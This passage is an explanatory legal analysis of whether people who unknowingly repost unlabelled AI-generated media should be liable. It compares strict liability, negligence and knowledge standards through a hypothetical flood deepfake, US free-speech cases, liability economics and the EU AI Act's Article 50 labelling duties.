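# Strict liability versus knowledge-based duties for disclosing AI-generated content

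## Who can owe a duty to disclose, and what fault means

A disclosure duty is a legal or contractual duty to tell an audience that someone used artificial intelligence to make or alter an image, video, sound recording or text. Such duties are new and spreading. In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* listed California, the European Union, India, South Korea and Vietnam among the places that had approved labelling rules or were about to apply them. Several large social media platforms have similar duties in their own rules. *Human or AI?* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025) cites a survey in which 82 percent of Canadian residents wanted platforms to label synthetic media and deepfakes.

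Strict liability and knowledge-based duties differ in how they treat someone who passes on AI-made content without knowing that it is AI-made. Under strict liability, a person who breaks the rule is liable regardless of what they knew or intended, or how carefully they checked. A knowledge-based duty applies only to someone who knew the content was AI-made or, in broader versions, should have known.

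Suppose a stranger makes a realistic video of a flooded street with an AI tool and puts no notice on it. Another person sees it, believes it is real and reposts it. That person is an unknowing sharer, meaning someone who passes on AI-made content from another source without knowing that it is AI-made. Such clips circulate often. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced a video of floodwater in downtown San Francisco to a TikTok account, which had posted it on 25 November with the notice "contains AI-generated media". Five days later it was on X with the caption "Downtown San Francisco this is just the beginning". Atkinson's *AI content masquerades as Nepal flood disaster coverage* examined a widely shared AI-made clip of a wave hitting a village street, which circulated alongside authentic footage of the deadly flash floods on the border of Nepal and Tibet in August 2026.

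Neither fact check established what any particular poster knew. Regulators and platforms usually don't know this at the start either, since they can see the post but not the poster's state of mind. The test case for all seven regimes that follow is what, if anything, happens to someone who reposts the unlabelled flood clip in good faith and for no money.

### From the tool to the feed

Up to five parties are involved in making and spreading the clip. A company builds the video generator, and the creator, here the stranger, types the prompt. A publisher or advertiser may then show the clip to an audience in the course of business. For example, a local news site might run it, or an insurer might use it to sell flood insurance. The sharer reposts it, and the platform hosts the post and recommends it to others.

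These parties differ in what they can know. The creator knows that the clip is AI-made, so a knowledge requirement makes little difference to the creator's duty. The tool maker knows that every output of its generator is AI-made, but not what customers will do with it. A publisher can ask a supplier where footage came from. A platform can run detection software, but it has an enormous number of posts to check. The sharer can usually judge only by looking at the clip. The fault standard therefore matters most for the parties furthest from the clip's creation.

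Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), a set of voluntary recommendations, divides the parties involved into builders, creators, and distributors and publishers. The groups overlap, since a social media company can build a generator and also host what people make with it. Among distributors, the framework separates media institutions, which choose what they run, from platforms, which mostly host other people's material. An ordinary user who reposts a clip fits neither description. The closest recommendation is that media institutions make "prompt adjustments" when they realise they have unknowingly distributed harmful synthetic content. That recommendation applies only once the institution knows, and a rule for sharers could work the same way, with no penalty for unknowingly reposting a clip but a duty to correct it on learning the truth.

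How roles are defined also decides who is liable. In the EU, a "deployer" is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority and not just privately. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that merely commissions an advertisement is not a deployer if it has no control over whether or how the agency uses AI. Partnership on AI, by contrast, says that people who commission synthetic media can count as creators, so the same client might have a duty under one scheme and none under the other. The Commission also treats an employee who follows instructions, such as an animator or a journalist, as part of the employer's operation, so the duty stays with the employer.

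### Labels and markings

Disclosure can mean a label or a marking. A label is a visible or audible notice that content is AI-made. A marking is machine-readable information in a file that shows the content's AI origin. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives digitally signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks as examples. Partnership on AI calls labels "direct" disclosure and markings "indirect" disclosure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, has one section on marking for companies that provide AI systems and another on labelling for deployers.

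Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024), in *In Transparency We Trust?*, compare markings to the hidden watermarks in banknotes. A customer can carry a forged note to the bank without suspecting anything, because checking the watermark takes a device the customer lacks. The Nepal clip posed a similar problem. Google's detection software found its invisible SynthID watermark, but the watermark did not help people who scrolled past the clip on Facebook.

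Both kinds of disclosure can be lost when people share content. Metadata is stored in the file alongside the picture or sound, and Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh note that many platforms and file-sharing methods strip it out. A watermark is part of the pixels or the sound itself and is harder to remove. Microsoft accepts in *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* that nobody can stop certain platforms from stripping these signals. A label on a post is lost when someone downloads the video and uploads it elsewhere. This may be how the San Francisco clip ended up on X with a caption that presented it as real.

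A marking becomes a label only if a platform reads it and acts on it. Indicator tested this by making more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posting them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 percent. YouTube labelled roughly half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. On those figures, a missing label is poor evidence that an image or video is real, though an ordinary user could easily assume that it is.

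A watermark in a video file does not give the person sharing it actual knowledge that the video is AI-generated. It might support a negligence claim, on the argument that a careful person would have run the video through a detector. It is fair to expect that of a newsroom, but it is a lot to ask of someone casually reposting a video.

### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade fault by state of mind, and the *Model Penal Code* sets out the grades clearly. Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* explains that the Code is a model rather than a law, and that many legislatures have adopted it in whole or in part. The Code deals with crimes, whereas many disclosure duties are civil or contractual, but the same grades can be used to describe fault there too.

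| Standard | What an enforcer must show | The flood clip |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive | The person wanted the audience to believe something false | Knows the clip is AI-made and posts it so that neighbours will think the street is under water |
| Actual knowledge | The person in fact knew the relevant thing, here that the content was AI-made | Recognises the clip as AI-made and reposts it because it looks striking, with no wish to fool anyone |
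| Recklessness | The person was aware of a serious risk that the content was false or AI-made and went ahead | Reads comments calling the clip AI, thinks they may well be right and reposts it anyway |
| Negligence | The person failed to take the care a reasonable person would take | Never wonders about the clip, although a man in it visibly splits into two |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the person's state of mind | Runs the clip through a detector, which misses it, and reposts it |

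Where negligence is enough for an offence under the Code, so is recklessness, knowledge or purpose. Lowering the standard can therefore only add to the people covered. The table also shows that "did not know" covers people in very different positions. The reckless sharer suspected the truth, the negligent one missed an obvious clue, and the last one did everything anybody could reasonably ask. The person in the test case sincerely believes the clip is real, so they are not reckless. Whether they are negligent depends on how good the fake is.

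The border between knowledge and recklessness is less sharp than it looks in the table. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". Someone who strongly suspects that a clip is AI-made and avoids checking may therefore count as knowing. A sharer who sincerely believes that the clip is not AI-made does not count as knowing, even if that belief is foolish.

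Recklessness and negligence both concern a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A reckless person notices the risk and disregards it, while a negligent person fails to notice it but should have. Criminal negligence under the Code also requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. Ordinary civil negligence does not, so "should have known" can cover more people in a civil statute than in a criminal one.

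Whether a law requires negligence or recklessness can decide whether someone who unknowingly shares a deepfake is liable. Minnesota made it a crime in 2023 to spread certain deepfakes before an election. According to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), the offence covered a person who "knows or should have known" that the item was a deepfake and who meant to harm a candidate or influence the result. State and Federal Communications' *Minnesota Bill Addressing Deep Fakes Passed Before Adjournment* (2024) reported that legislators then replaced the "should have known" test with reckless disregard, from 1 August 2024. A partisan who shared a convincing fake without ever suspecting it could have been guilty through negligence under the old wording, but is outside the offence under the new one.

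Some rules name no mental state. For crimes, the Code then requires at least recklessness. When a civil rule doesn't mention knowledge, courts may not read in a similar requirement, and the rule can then impose strict liability.

### Knowledge of what?

A rule that requires "knowledge" is incomplete unless it specifies what the person must know. This could be, for example, that the content is AI-made, that it misleads, or that a label is missing.

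New York's advertising law takes AI origin as the relevant fact. As McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* describes it, the duty applies to a person with actual knowledge that a synthetic performer, a human-like figure made with AI, is in the advertisement. An older Minnesota provision on campaign statements, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2023* (2023), turns on falsity: the person must know that the information is false or communicate it with reckless disregard of whether it is. How the information was produced is irrelevant there. (The provision has had constitutional trouble of its own, which a federal appeals court discussed in 2014.)

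A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. Atkinson found Facebook users sharing a video of an elephant rescuing a man from floodwater, supposedly in Nepal, although the clip came from India. Someone who posted it knowing this would know that the post misled people, even though no AI was involved. Someone who posts the AI flood clip in a group for visual-effects hobbyists knows that it is AI-made but misleads nobody. A person who reposts a labelled clip from TikTok may know that it is AI-made but wrongly assume that the label will travel with it.

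The unknowing sharer does not know that the flood clip is AI-made or misleading. They can see that it has no label, but they see no reason why it should have one. They would still be liable under a rule that required only knowledge that a label was absent, so a duty's exact wording matters when deciding whether to call it "knowledge-based".

Under the Code, not knowing that a rule exists is normally no defence. A requirement of actual knowledge about the content does not protect a person who knows that the clip is AI-made but has never heard of a disclosure duty.

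### Three choices that fix a regime

How a regime treats someone who shares AI-generated content that another person created depends on who owes the duty to disclose, what that person must have known, and what the sanction is. If only creators must disclose, the sharer is not liable however strict the rule is, so the other two choices are irrelevant to them. The fault standard becomes critical when the duty covers everyone who posts.

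Sanctions vary even more than fault standards. The mildest is a label, which YouTube now adds to videos that its systems identify as AI-generated, whether or not the creator disclosed the AI use, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026). A platform can also reduce a post's reach, which Partnership on AI lists among the possible responses to harmful synthetic media. A more severe sanction is lost income. Lockhart and Tessono reported that, as of March 2025, YouTube creators who consistently failed to disclose risked suspension from the programme that pays them. The New York law sets civil penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Other laws let an injured person claim damages. The harshest sanction is jail, which FindLaw, a legal reference site, lists among the possible penalties for Minnesota's election offence.

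A no-fault label is therefore very different from a no-fault fine, although "strict" describes both. The label corrects the audience's understanding and involves no finding that the sharer did anything wrong. An accurate label does the sharer little harm beyond some embarrassment. The label may also achieve little. In a survey experiment with 2,472 Canadian residents, Lockhart and Tessono found that small labels on a mock Facebook feed had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. In their study, only a full-screen label, which blocked the content until the user removed it, significantly reduced exposure.

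A no-fault fine can penalise someone who checked the clip and found nothing wrong. Defenders of such fines argue that it is hard to prove what a person knew, while critics argue that cautious people would stop sharing true footage. The *Model Penal Code* allows strict liability, which it calls "absolute liability", mainly for "violations", its lowest grade of offence, which carry no prison term. Under that approach, a legislature could let courts fine the person who reposted the flood clip without proof of fault, but would have to require such proof for a jail sentence.

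## The arguments for and against penalising people who did not know

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay for *The Atlantic*, the American philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett compared AI systems that pose as human beings to forged money. According to the excerpts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he wanted legislatures to outlaw both the creation of counterfeit people and the "passing along" of them. AI developers would build in watermarks modelled on the EURion Constellation, a pattern printed on most of the world's banknotes. Makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that detects the watermark and interrupts a fake message with a warning. Dennett called for "horrific penalties" for people who disable the watermarks or pass along technology stripped of them. He also wanted companies to be liable for "any misuse of the products".

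Most of this is aimed at companies and people who tamper with watermarks. Only the ban on passing along applies to ordinary users, and it probably wouldn't cover the flood clip, which shows a fake street rather than an AI system posing as a person. But the reasoning easily extends to the clip. Dennett worried that fakes weaken the trust democracy depends on, and a convincing fake flood can do that even if the person who reposted it was also fooled.

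### What happens to someone holding a forged note

US law treats the innocent holder of a forged banknote more gently than Dennett's comparison suggests. Under the U.S. Code's *Uttering counterfeit obligations or securities* (2017), passing a forged note is a crime, with up to 20 years in prison, only if the person acts "with intent to defraud". A shopper who unknowingly pays with a forged $20 note therefore commits no crime. *Passing or Attempting to Pass Counterfeit Obligations*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, requires prosecutors to prove both that intent and that the defendant knew the note was counterfeit, which is the most demanding standard of fault.

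Whoever ends up with a counterfeit $20 note loses the $20, even if they did not know it was fake. The Federal Reserve's *How do I determine if a banknote is genuine?* explains that nobody can exchange a counterfeit for a genuine note, and tells people who suspect they have one to contact the police. Banks bear the same loss. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Handling Counterfeit Currency* says that when a Reserve Bank finds a counterfeit in a bank's deposit, it sends the note to the Secret Service and charges the bank's account for the difference.

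The money analogy therefore supports a loss without fault but a punishment only with fault. For the flood clip, the nearest equivalent is a platform that labels the post or stops recommending it, whatever the sharer believed, while any fine waits for proof of knowledge. The size of the loss matters too. A forged $20 note costs its holder $20, which is enough to make a cashier look twice but not enough to make shops refuse cash. A $1,000 fine for a repost that earned nothing is out of all proportion to the transaction. Banknotes are also easier to check than videos, because anyone can learn to look for the watermark and the security thread. (Even so, the Federal Reserve warns that counterfeit detection pens can give false results.)

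### Proof, care and the amount of sharing

The practical argument for strict liability is that it is hard to prove what someone knew. A person who reposts a clip with one tap leaves little evidence of what they were thinking, and anyone accused can claim they were fooled. If enforcers had to disprove that claim every time, they would probably pursue only the most blatant cases, and people who did know would learn to deny it.

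There is usually some evidence of what the sharer knew, though. They may have replied to comments calling the clip fake, or posted it again after a platform labelled it. Collecting such evidence for a very large number of small cases, however, takes a lot of effort. A lighter burden of proof would reduce that effort, but Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, used an economic model to show that while it deters more harmful acts, it also discourages harmless ones that might be mistaken for them.

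A second argument is that the audience is misled just as much whether or not the sharer knew. In *Something AI Should Tell You* (2024), Fisher argues that people trust realistic images because cameras record what was in front of them, while generative AI can produce equally realistic pictures of things that never happened. Fisher concludes that platforms should enforce a duty to label such content. This is a good reason to label the flood clip regardless of fault, but a weaker reason to fine the person who posted it.

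The economic argument is more general. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how the two rules affect people whose activities put others at risk. It treats how carefully people do something and how much of it they do as separate decisions.

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the model in a simple form. Let *x* be what a person spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm if one happens. The best level of care, *x\**, minimises the total cost to society, *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability the person pays for both the care and any harm, so they bear that total cost and choose *x\**. Under negligence they also choose *x\** if the court sets it as the standard, because taking that much care is the cheapest way to avoid liability. A court applying strict liability has to observe only the harm, while in a negligence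 case it must also work out how much care was reasonable and how much the defendant took.

Strict liability and negligence lead to different amounts of activity. In Shavell's example, a careful driver still occasionally hits a pedestrian. Under negligence the driver does not pay for the harm, and so has no reason to consider that risk when deciding whether to make a trip. Each extra trip costs the driver *x\** but costs society *x\* + p(x\*)h*, so people drive too much. Under strict liability the driver bears the full cost and makes only the trips that are worth it.

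Someone who sensibly checks every clip but reposts fifty a day will still share a few fakes. Strict liability gives this person a reason to post less, but a negligence rule does not.

Two of the model's assumptions fit sharing badly. The first is that the person doing the activity gets the benefit. A driver gets most of the benefit of a trip, but much of the benefit of real flood footage goes to viewers, who learn that a road is closed. A sharer who has to pay for the harm of fakes but receives only part of the benefit of true clips will share too little. The second assumption is that the payment equals the harm done. A fixed fine might far exceed the harm of a repost that twelve people saw, or fall far short of the harm of one that started a panic.

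Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, reports that courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell thinks the second requirement is a mistake. Reposting videos is common, so it would fail the current test. Even if courts dropped the requirement that an activity be uncommon, supporters of strict liability would still have to show that ordinary reposting is dangerous enough.

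### How US courts reason from error to fault

American courts have often had to decide whether the law may punish people for speech without proof of fault. Their rulings don't bind other countries or private platforms enforcing their own rules, but the reasoning is useful there too.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. California* (1959) is the closest case to someone unknowingly sharing AI-generated content. A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a bookshop, and the California courts applied it even to owners who did not know what was in the book. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Smith v. California*, the bookseller Eleazer Smith was sentenced to 30 days in jail for stocking *Sweeter Than Life*, a novel he had never read.

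The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It accepted that the Constitution does not protect obscene books, and assumed for argument's sake that this one was obscene, but it was concerned about the effect on other books. A bookseller who risks jail for any obscene book on his shelves will stock only what he has inspected, and nobody can read every book in a shop. The Court wrote that "the bookseller's burden would become the public's burden", because lawful books would disappear along with the obscene ones.

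The city compared its ordinance to food and drug laws, which can hold a seller liable for impure food however careful the seller was. The Court agreed that legislatures may make food distributors "the strictest censors of their merchandise", but it treated booksellers differently because the Constitution protects the circulation of books. It also rejected the argument that sellers would lie about what they knew, reasoning that courts can infer knowledge from the circumstances.

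The ruling concerned only a criminal penalty with no mental element, and the justices expressly left open whether a bookseller might sometimes have a duty to investigate. Justice Hugo Black, who agreed with the result, doubted that a knowledge requirement would protect booksellers much. He argued that if prosecutors could prove knowledge as easily as his colleagues said, censors would only have to add a few words to their old laws.

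Libel law moved the same way in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed a civil rights advertisement containing factual errors, and an Alabama jury awarded a local official $500,000. The Supreme Court threw out the award and required officials to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Later rulings extended the test to other public figures, and the Taipei Times (2023) describes it in that form. The *New York Times* could have caught the errors by checking the advertisement against its own files, but the Court treated its failure to do so as negligence at most, which was not enough for liability. People who discuss public affairs inevitably get some things wrong. If every error can lead to damages, they will also hold back true statements they are not sure they could prove.

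*Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) set a lower standard of fault for claims by private individuals, who have less opportunity to reply in the media and have not sought public attention. The Court let states choose their own standard, as long as they did not impose liability without fault. States could therefore require only negligence, though a plaintiff who wanted punitive damages still had to show knowledge or recklessness. Across the libel cases, the fault standard depends on what is at stake for each side.

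The Court reasoned similarly about threats in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent a musician, Coles Whalen, hundreds of Facebook messages, and a jury convicted him of stalking. State courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also show at least recklessness about whether the messages would be taken as threats. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that lawful speakers may stay silent because they fear misjudging whether a statement is a threat, fear that the legal system will misjudge it, or fear the cost of defending a case even if they win.

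All three fears apply to the flood clip. The person may wrongly think it is real, a regulator may wrongly think that genuine footage is AI-made, and either dispute would take time and money. An actual-knowledge rule removes the first fear almost completely. It reduces the second, because an enforcer who is wrong about the clip must also prove knowledge. It does much less to reduce legal costs, because anyone accused of knowing must still answer the accusation.

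Kagan acknowledged that the rule would protect some real threats, because the state cannot always prove what a speaker was thinking. Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that a threat does the same injury whatever its author intended, and that the legal definition of a threat is already narrow enough to protect innocent speech. The same could be said of a disclosure duty confined to realistic clips of serious events. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Counterman v. Colorado* adds that stalking itself silences people, as when Whalen cancelled performances. A person who keeps finding fake videos of themselves online might similarly withdraw, so lenient rules can also deter speech.

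Much of the theory behind this comes from *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), in which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer used "chilling effect" for what happens when a rule against unprotected speech also deters protected speech. He argued that courts make mistakes speakers cannot predict, so cautious people avoid speech that comes close to breaking the rule. No rule can prevent courts both from penalising protected speech and from letting unprotected speech go unpunished, so lawmakers have to choose which mistake to risk more. Schauer held that penalising protected speech is the worse error, which justifies rules that deliberately let some guilty speakers go, such as a fault requirement.

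*Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, finds that the Supreme Court has never set a test for how much chill invalidates a law and has treated similar claims inconsistently. Scholars also disagree about whether chill is the real reason for fault requirements. Alexander (2016), in *Free Speech and Speaker's Intent*, argues that a speaker's state of mind matters to free speech law only if punishing that speaker would deter others. Kendrick (2014), in *Free Speech and Guilty Minds*, thinks strict liability for speech is objectionable in itself because of the speaker's autonomy. If researchers found that fines for unlabelled clips barely changed what people share, Alexander's reason for protecting people who shared them unknowingly would largely disappear, but Kendrick's would not.

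### The sharer's sums

Strict liability can make people more careful about what they share, but it can also stop them from sharing at all. Suppose that sharing a clip is worth 1 to the sharer, that the penalty for sharing unlabelled AI content is 100, and that 2 percent of the clips the person might share are unlabelled AI content that an enforcer will catch. Sharing without checking then has an expected penalty of 2, which is more than the clip is worth, so the person shares nothing, even though 98 percent of the clips would have brought no penalty.

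Suppose a person can check for AI content, with a burden of 0.5 in time and trouble. If the check finds any, the person can add a label.

| Rule and choice | Cost of check | Expected penalty | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no check | 0 | 2 | 2 | Stays silent |
| Strict liability, check that cuts the risk to 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Checks and shares |
| Strict liability, check that cuts the risk to 1% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Stays silent |
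| Actual knowledge, no check | 0 | 0 | 0 | Shares |

With the good check, strict liability works as Shavell's model predicts, and any penalty between about 28 and 250 leads the person to run the check and then share. With the weak check, the person gives up on sharing. No penalty would lead them to run the weak check and then share, because sharing after that check is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 50, and below 50 the person does better by skipping the check and taking the risk.

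Across a million such clips, the actual-knowledge rule leaves all of them in circulation, including 20,000 unlabelled AI clips that an enforcer could have caught. Strict liability with the good check cuts that number to 2,000 and leaves the other 980,000 clips in circulation. With only the weak check, strict liability removes all one million.

Deterring people from sharing clips is sometimes the right outcome. If each of those fakes does 100 of harm, the average clip has an expected harm of 2 and is worth sharing only if viewers gain more than 1 on top of what the sharer gains. If each fake does 10 of harm, the expected harm is 0.2 and the penalty deters people from sharing clips that are worth sharing. The example also assumes that people know the rule and weigh the odds. Someone who has never heard of the rule will not take more care or share less because of it, but can still be fined.

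Strict liability depends on checks that are easy and reliable. Dennett's proposal included having phones and computers warn people automatically. A device that did so reliably would make checking take almost no effort, and few people could then claim to have been fooled. Without one, a person can take care before sharing something and still be fined. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) found in an experiment that punishing innocent people weakened deterrence more than letting guilty people go. Fining a careful sharer is not an error under strict liability, but it has a similar effect on incentives because it reduces the benefit of being careful.

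Smith could not make an obscene book lawful by putting a sticker on it, but a sharer worried about a disclosure duty can write "may be AI" on every clip. If that satisfies the rule and costs less than 0.7, it is cheaper than even the good check. Strict liability would then lead people to label a great deal of genuine footage. Fisher warns that people's trust in labels can diverge from the labels' accuracy, and indiscriminate labelling would make that more likely. A strict rule would probably also need some penalty for false labels, which would again raise the problem of penalising honest mistakes.

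### Between strict liability and actual knowledge

Negligence does better than strict liability when checks are imperfect. If a court accepts the weak check as reasonable care, the sharer pays 0.5 for it, faces no penalty if a fake slips through, and shares the content. But reasonable care is hard to define for someone scrolling on a phone. If people cannot tell whether a quick look at the comments is enough, many will behave as though liability were strict. A regulator could reduce that uncertainty by listing steps that are sufficient, such as keeping any existing label and looking for a platform's AI notice, but it would have to update the list as fakes improve.

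Another option is to leave the first share unpenalised and require the sharer to correct it after notice. The forged note is similar, since a shopper who learns that it is fake and spends it anyway is in a very different position from one who never noticed. This rule spares people from having to check in advance. It also makes knowledge much easier to prove, because an enforcer can point to the message that told the sharer about the clip. The weakness is that a flood video may do most of its harm in the first few hours, before anyone sends a notice.

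Notices that a video is AI-generated can be wrong. If any stranger's complaint triggers the duty to disclose, someone who dislikes a genuine video can get it taken down by calling it AI-made, because a cautious sharer will remove it rather than argue. That risk is smaller if the notice has to give reasons, the sharer can dispute it, and the required correction is a label rather than removal.

A third approach keeps strict liability but limits it to professionals. Shavell's analysis of businesses partly supports this. Strictly liable taxi companies would raise fares to cover the accidents they cause, so passengers would pay the true cost of the ride. Similarly, an insurer that uses flood footage in an advertisement can ask its agency where the footage came from, write a warranty into the contract and budget for the remaining risk, none of which is possible for someone who reposts the clip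 for no money.

Being a professional is not enough by itself, however. Smith was one, and the Supreme Court still thought it unreasonable to expect him to know every book in his shop. The insurer differs from Smith because it runs a handful of advertisements and chooses each of them. A platform is also a business, but it carries far more posts than its staff could look at, so its position is closer to Smith's than to the insurer's.

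## The EU AI Act: a duty on those who use AI, not on those who share

The EU's AI Act also applies its labelling duty only to professionals, and only if they used the AI system themselves. The rules are in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides the duties between providers, who develop AI systems, or have them developed, and market them under their own name, and deployers, who use those systems for more than private purposes.

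Article 50 does not mention knowledge, intent or carelessness. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated working copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers "shall ensure" that AI output carries a marking, and deployers "shall disclose" that a deep fake is AI-made. Read literally, these duties impose strict liability. But a knowledge requirement would excuse very few deployers, because a company that types a prompt into a video generator knows where the video came from. The person who reposts the flood clip has no duty under Article 50 because they did not use an AI system.

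### What providers and deployers must do

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. The methods must be effective, robust, reliable and compatible with other companies' systems, as far as technically feasible, taking cost into account. Standard editing is exempt. In its guidelines of 20 July 2026, the European Commission treats spellchecking, noise removal and red-eye correction as exempt, but not face swaps or realistic videos of events that never happened.

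The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gave providers with systems on the market before 2 August four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to comply with the marking rule without disrupting the market. Deployers got no extra time. They need not label deep fakes generated before 2 August, but for text the publication date counts, so an article generated in July and published in September falls under the new rule.

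Providers must also give people a way to detect the marking. Article 50(5) requires disclosure no later than a person's first exposure to the content, but people can't see the marking. The Commission therefore treats "first exposure" to a marking as the moment when someone opens the detection tool to check the content. This helps a sharer only if they doubt the flood clip. If the tools work well, they will provide the easy, reliable check on which the case for strict liability depends, but the Act doesn't require sharers to use them.

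Some clips will have no marking even if every provider complies. The guidelines do not apply the duty to a company outside the EU just because its system's output reaches the EU incidentally or unforeseeably. The duty covers open-source systems, but someone who publishes only a model, without a complete system around it, is encouraged but not required to help with marking. A hobbyist who runs such a model at home could therefore make an unmarked flood video without anyone breaking Article 50(2).

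Article 50(4) makes the deployer responsible for labels. People must be able to see or hear the label without a special tool, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's marking. A sentence in the terms of use is not enough, and a notice at the start of a video may need repeating if viewers are likely to join later. For a deep fake in an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer can choose a form of disclosure that does not spoil the work.

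Article 50(5) applies separately to each person who sees the content. The Commission therefore expects deployers with complicated distribution chains to take proportionate steps to keep their labels visible, for example through contracts with distributors. An insurer that generates its own flood advertisement should make sure the websites running it do not crop out the label. This duty stays with the insurer, and the websites do not become deployers by showing the advertisement.

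### Using an AI system and passing on its output

The European Commission says that a deployer's "authority" over an AI system means taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, including its outputs. This doesn't require technical control, so a company that uses someone else's online generator can still be a deployer. A company also remains a deployer if it hires a freelancer to operate the system on its behalf and under its control. But an advertiser that lets its agency decide whether to use the system is not a deployer. New York and California differ on what such an advertiser must know.

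The rule also applies to deployers outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will use the output. Posting a deep fake on the open internet meets this condition. A Californian company that publishes a realistic AI flood video on its website can therefore have a disclosure duty under EU law, unless the video reaches Europeans only through channels that the company could not foresee or control.

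People and businesses that only pass on someone else's AI content are not deployers. The guidelines give platforms and broadcasters as examples and state that they are not "responsible and liable under the AI Act". The Commission strongly encourages them to keep existing labels and markings and to help audiences detect AI content. Other rules may go further. For example, media law or professional standards might require a broadcaster to label a private person's deep fake when showing it.

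The guidelines also say that labelling content, or using labelled content, does not make someone a deployer. Otherwise, a careful person who added "this looks AI-made" to the flood clip might take on a legal duty that someone who shared it without a label would avoid.

This protects more people than an actual-knowledge rule would. Article 50 places no duty even on someone who recognises the flood clip as AI-made and reposts it as real footage, or who crops out a label before posting. National laws on fraud or defamation might still apply to them. China, by contrast, places duties on everyone who posts.

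The EU's choice follows from what the Act regulates. In *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines*, Lemke and Böswald, researchers at the think tank interface, point out that the Act governs AI systems and their use. They leave content as such to the Digital Services Act and national law. They also argue that labels alone are not enough, because labels do not show whether content is accurate. A harmless AI picture, for example, gets the same label as a misleading one.

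### Personal use, before and after the final guidelines

Someone who makes a deep fake at home has used an AI system, so they cannot rely on the reasoning that protects people who only share one. They rely instead on Article 2(10), which excludes people who use AI in a "purely personal, non-professional activity". The Commission changed its interpretation of that phrase between May and July 2026.

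The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), issued for consultation in May, did not extend the exclusion to publicly posted deep fakes that might affect public discourse on matters of public interest. A person who made a deep fake of the local mayor to criticise a policy and posted it on social media would have had to label it, while AI-made Christmas cards for relatives needed no label. The exclusion in the draft also did not cover criminal activity, even if nobody made money from it.

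heise online's *AI Transparency* reported the political part of the draft as a labelling duty for privately made content that could influence political opinion, once it was on a social platform. The draft did not cover every public post. A realistic AI video of someone's dog on a surfboard would probably have stayed exempt, since it has little to do with public debate. A fake flood in the middle of a large city is much closer to the mayor example, because public safety and the environment are both matters of public interest.

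The European Commission dropped both limits in the final text, whose examples of excluded personal use include making deep fakes in a personal capacity and posting them on social media. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, repeats the point and adds the main qualification that people who regularly gain an economic benefit from the activity are professionals, and therefore deployers.

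| Person or company | May draft | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the video generator | Must mark the clip | Must mark the clip |
| Private person who generates the flood clip and posts it publicly | Probably must label it | No labelling duty |
| Creator who earns regular income from AI disaster clips | Must label it | Must label it |
| Insurer that generates the clip for its own advertisement | Must label it | Must label it |
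| Person who reposts the clip, knowing or unknowing | No duty | No duty |

The change considerably narrows the duty and matters most for political and emergency content. Under the draft, a private person had to judge before posting whether a fake might affect public discourse, which is hard to do. The final version removes that uncertainty, which might have discouraged people from posting. But it also no longer requires the stranger who made the flood clip to label it, so the person who reposts it is less likely to be warned that it is AI-made.

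Lemke and Böswald had asked the Commission to confirm that sexual deepfakes made without consent, including those in private chats, fall outside the personal exclusion. The Commission instead removed the sentence about criminal activity. The exclusion leaves other EU and national laws in place, so removing the sentence does not make such images lawful. A separate ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

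The Court of Justice of the European Union may reject the Commission's generous reading of "purely personal", since the guidelines are not binding and only the Court can settle what the Act means. In *Lindqvist* (2003), which concerned similar wording in the data protection law of the time, the Court held that a church worker who had put information about colleagues on a public website could not rely on the exception for personal activities, because an indefinite number of people could read the page. If the Court took the same view of Article 2(10), the duty would cover more people than even the May draft did, since anyone who posted their own deep fake publicly might have to label it. Someone who only reposted another person's clip would still not be a deployer.

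### Deep fakes without an intent to deceive

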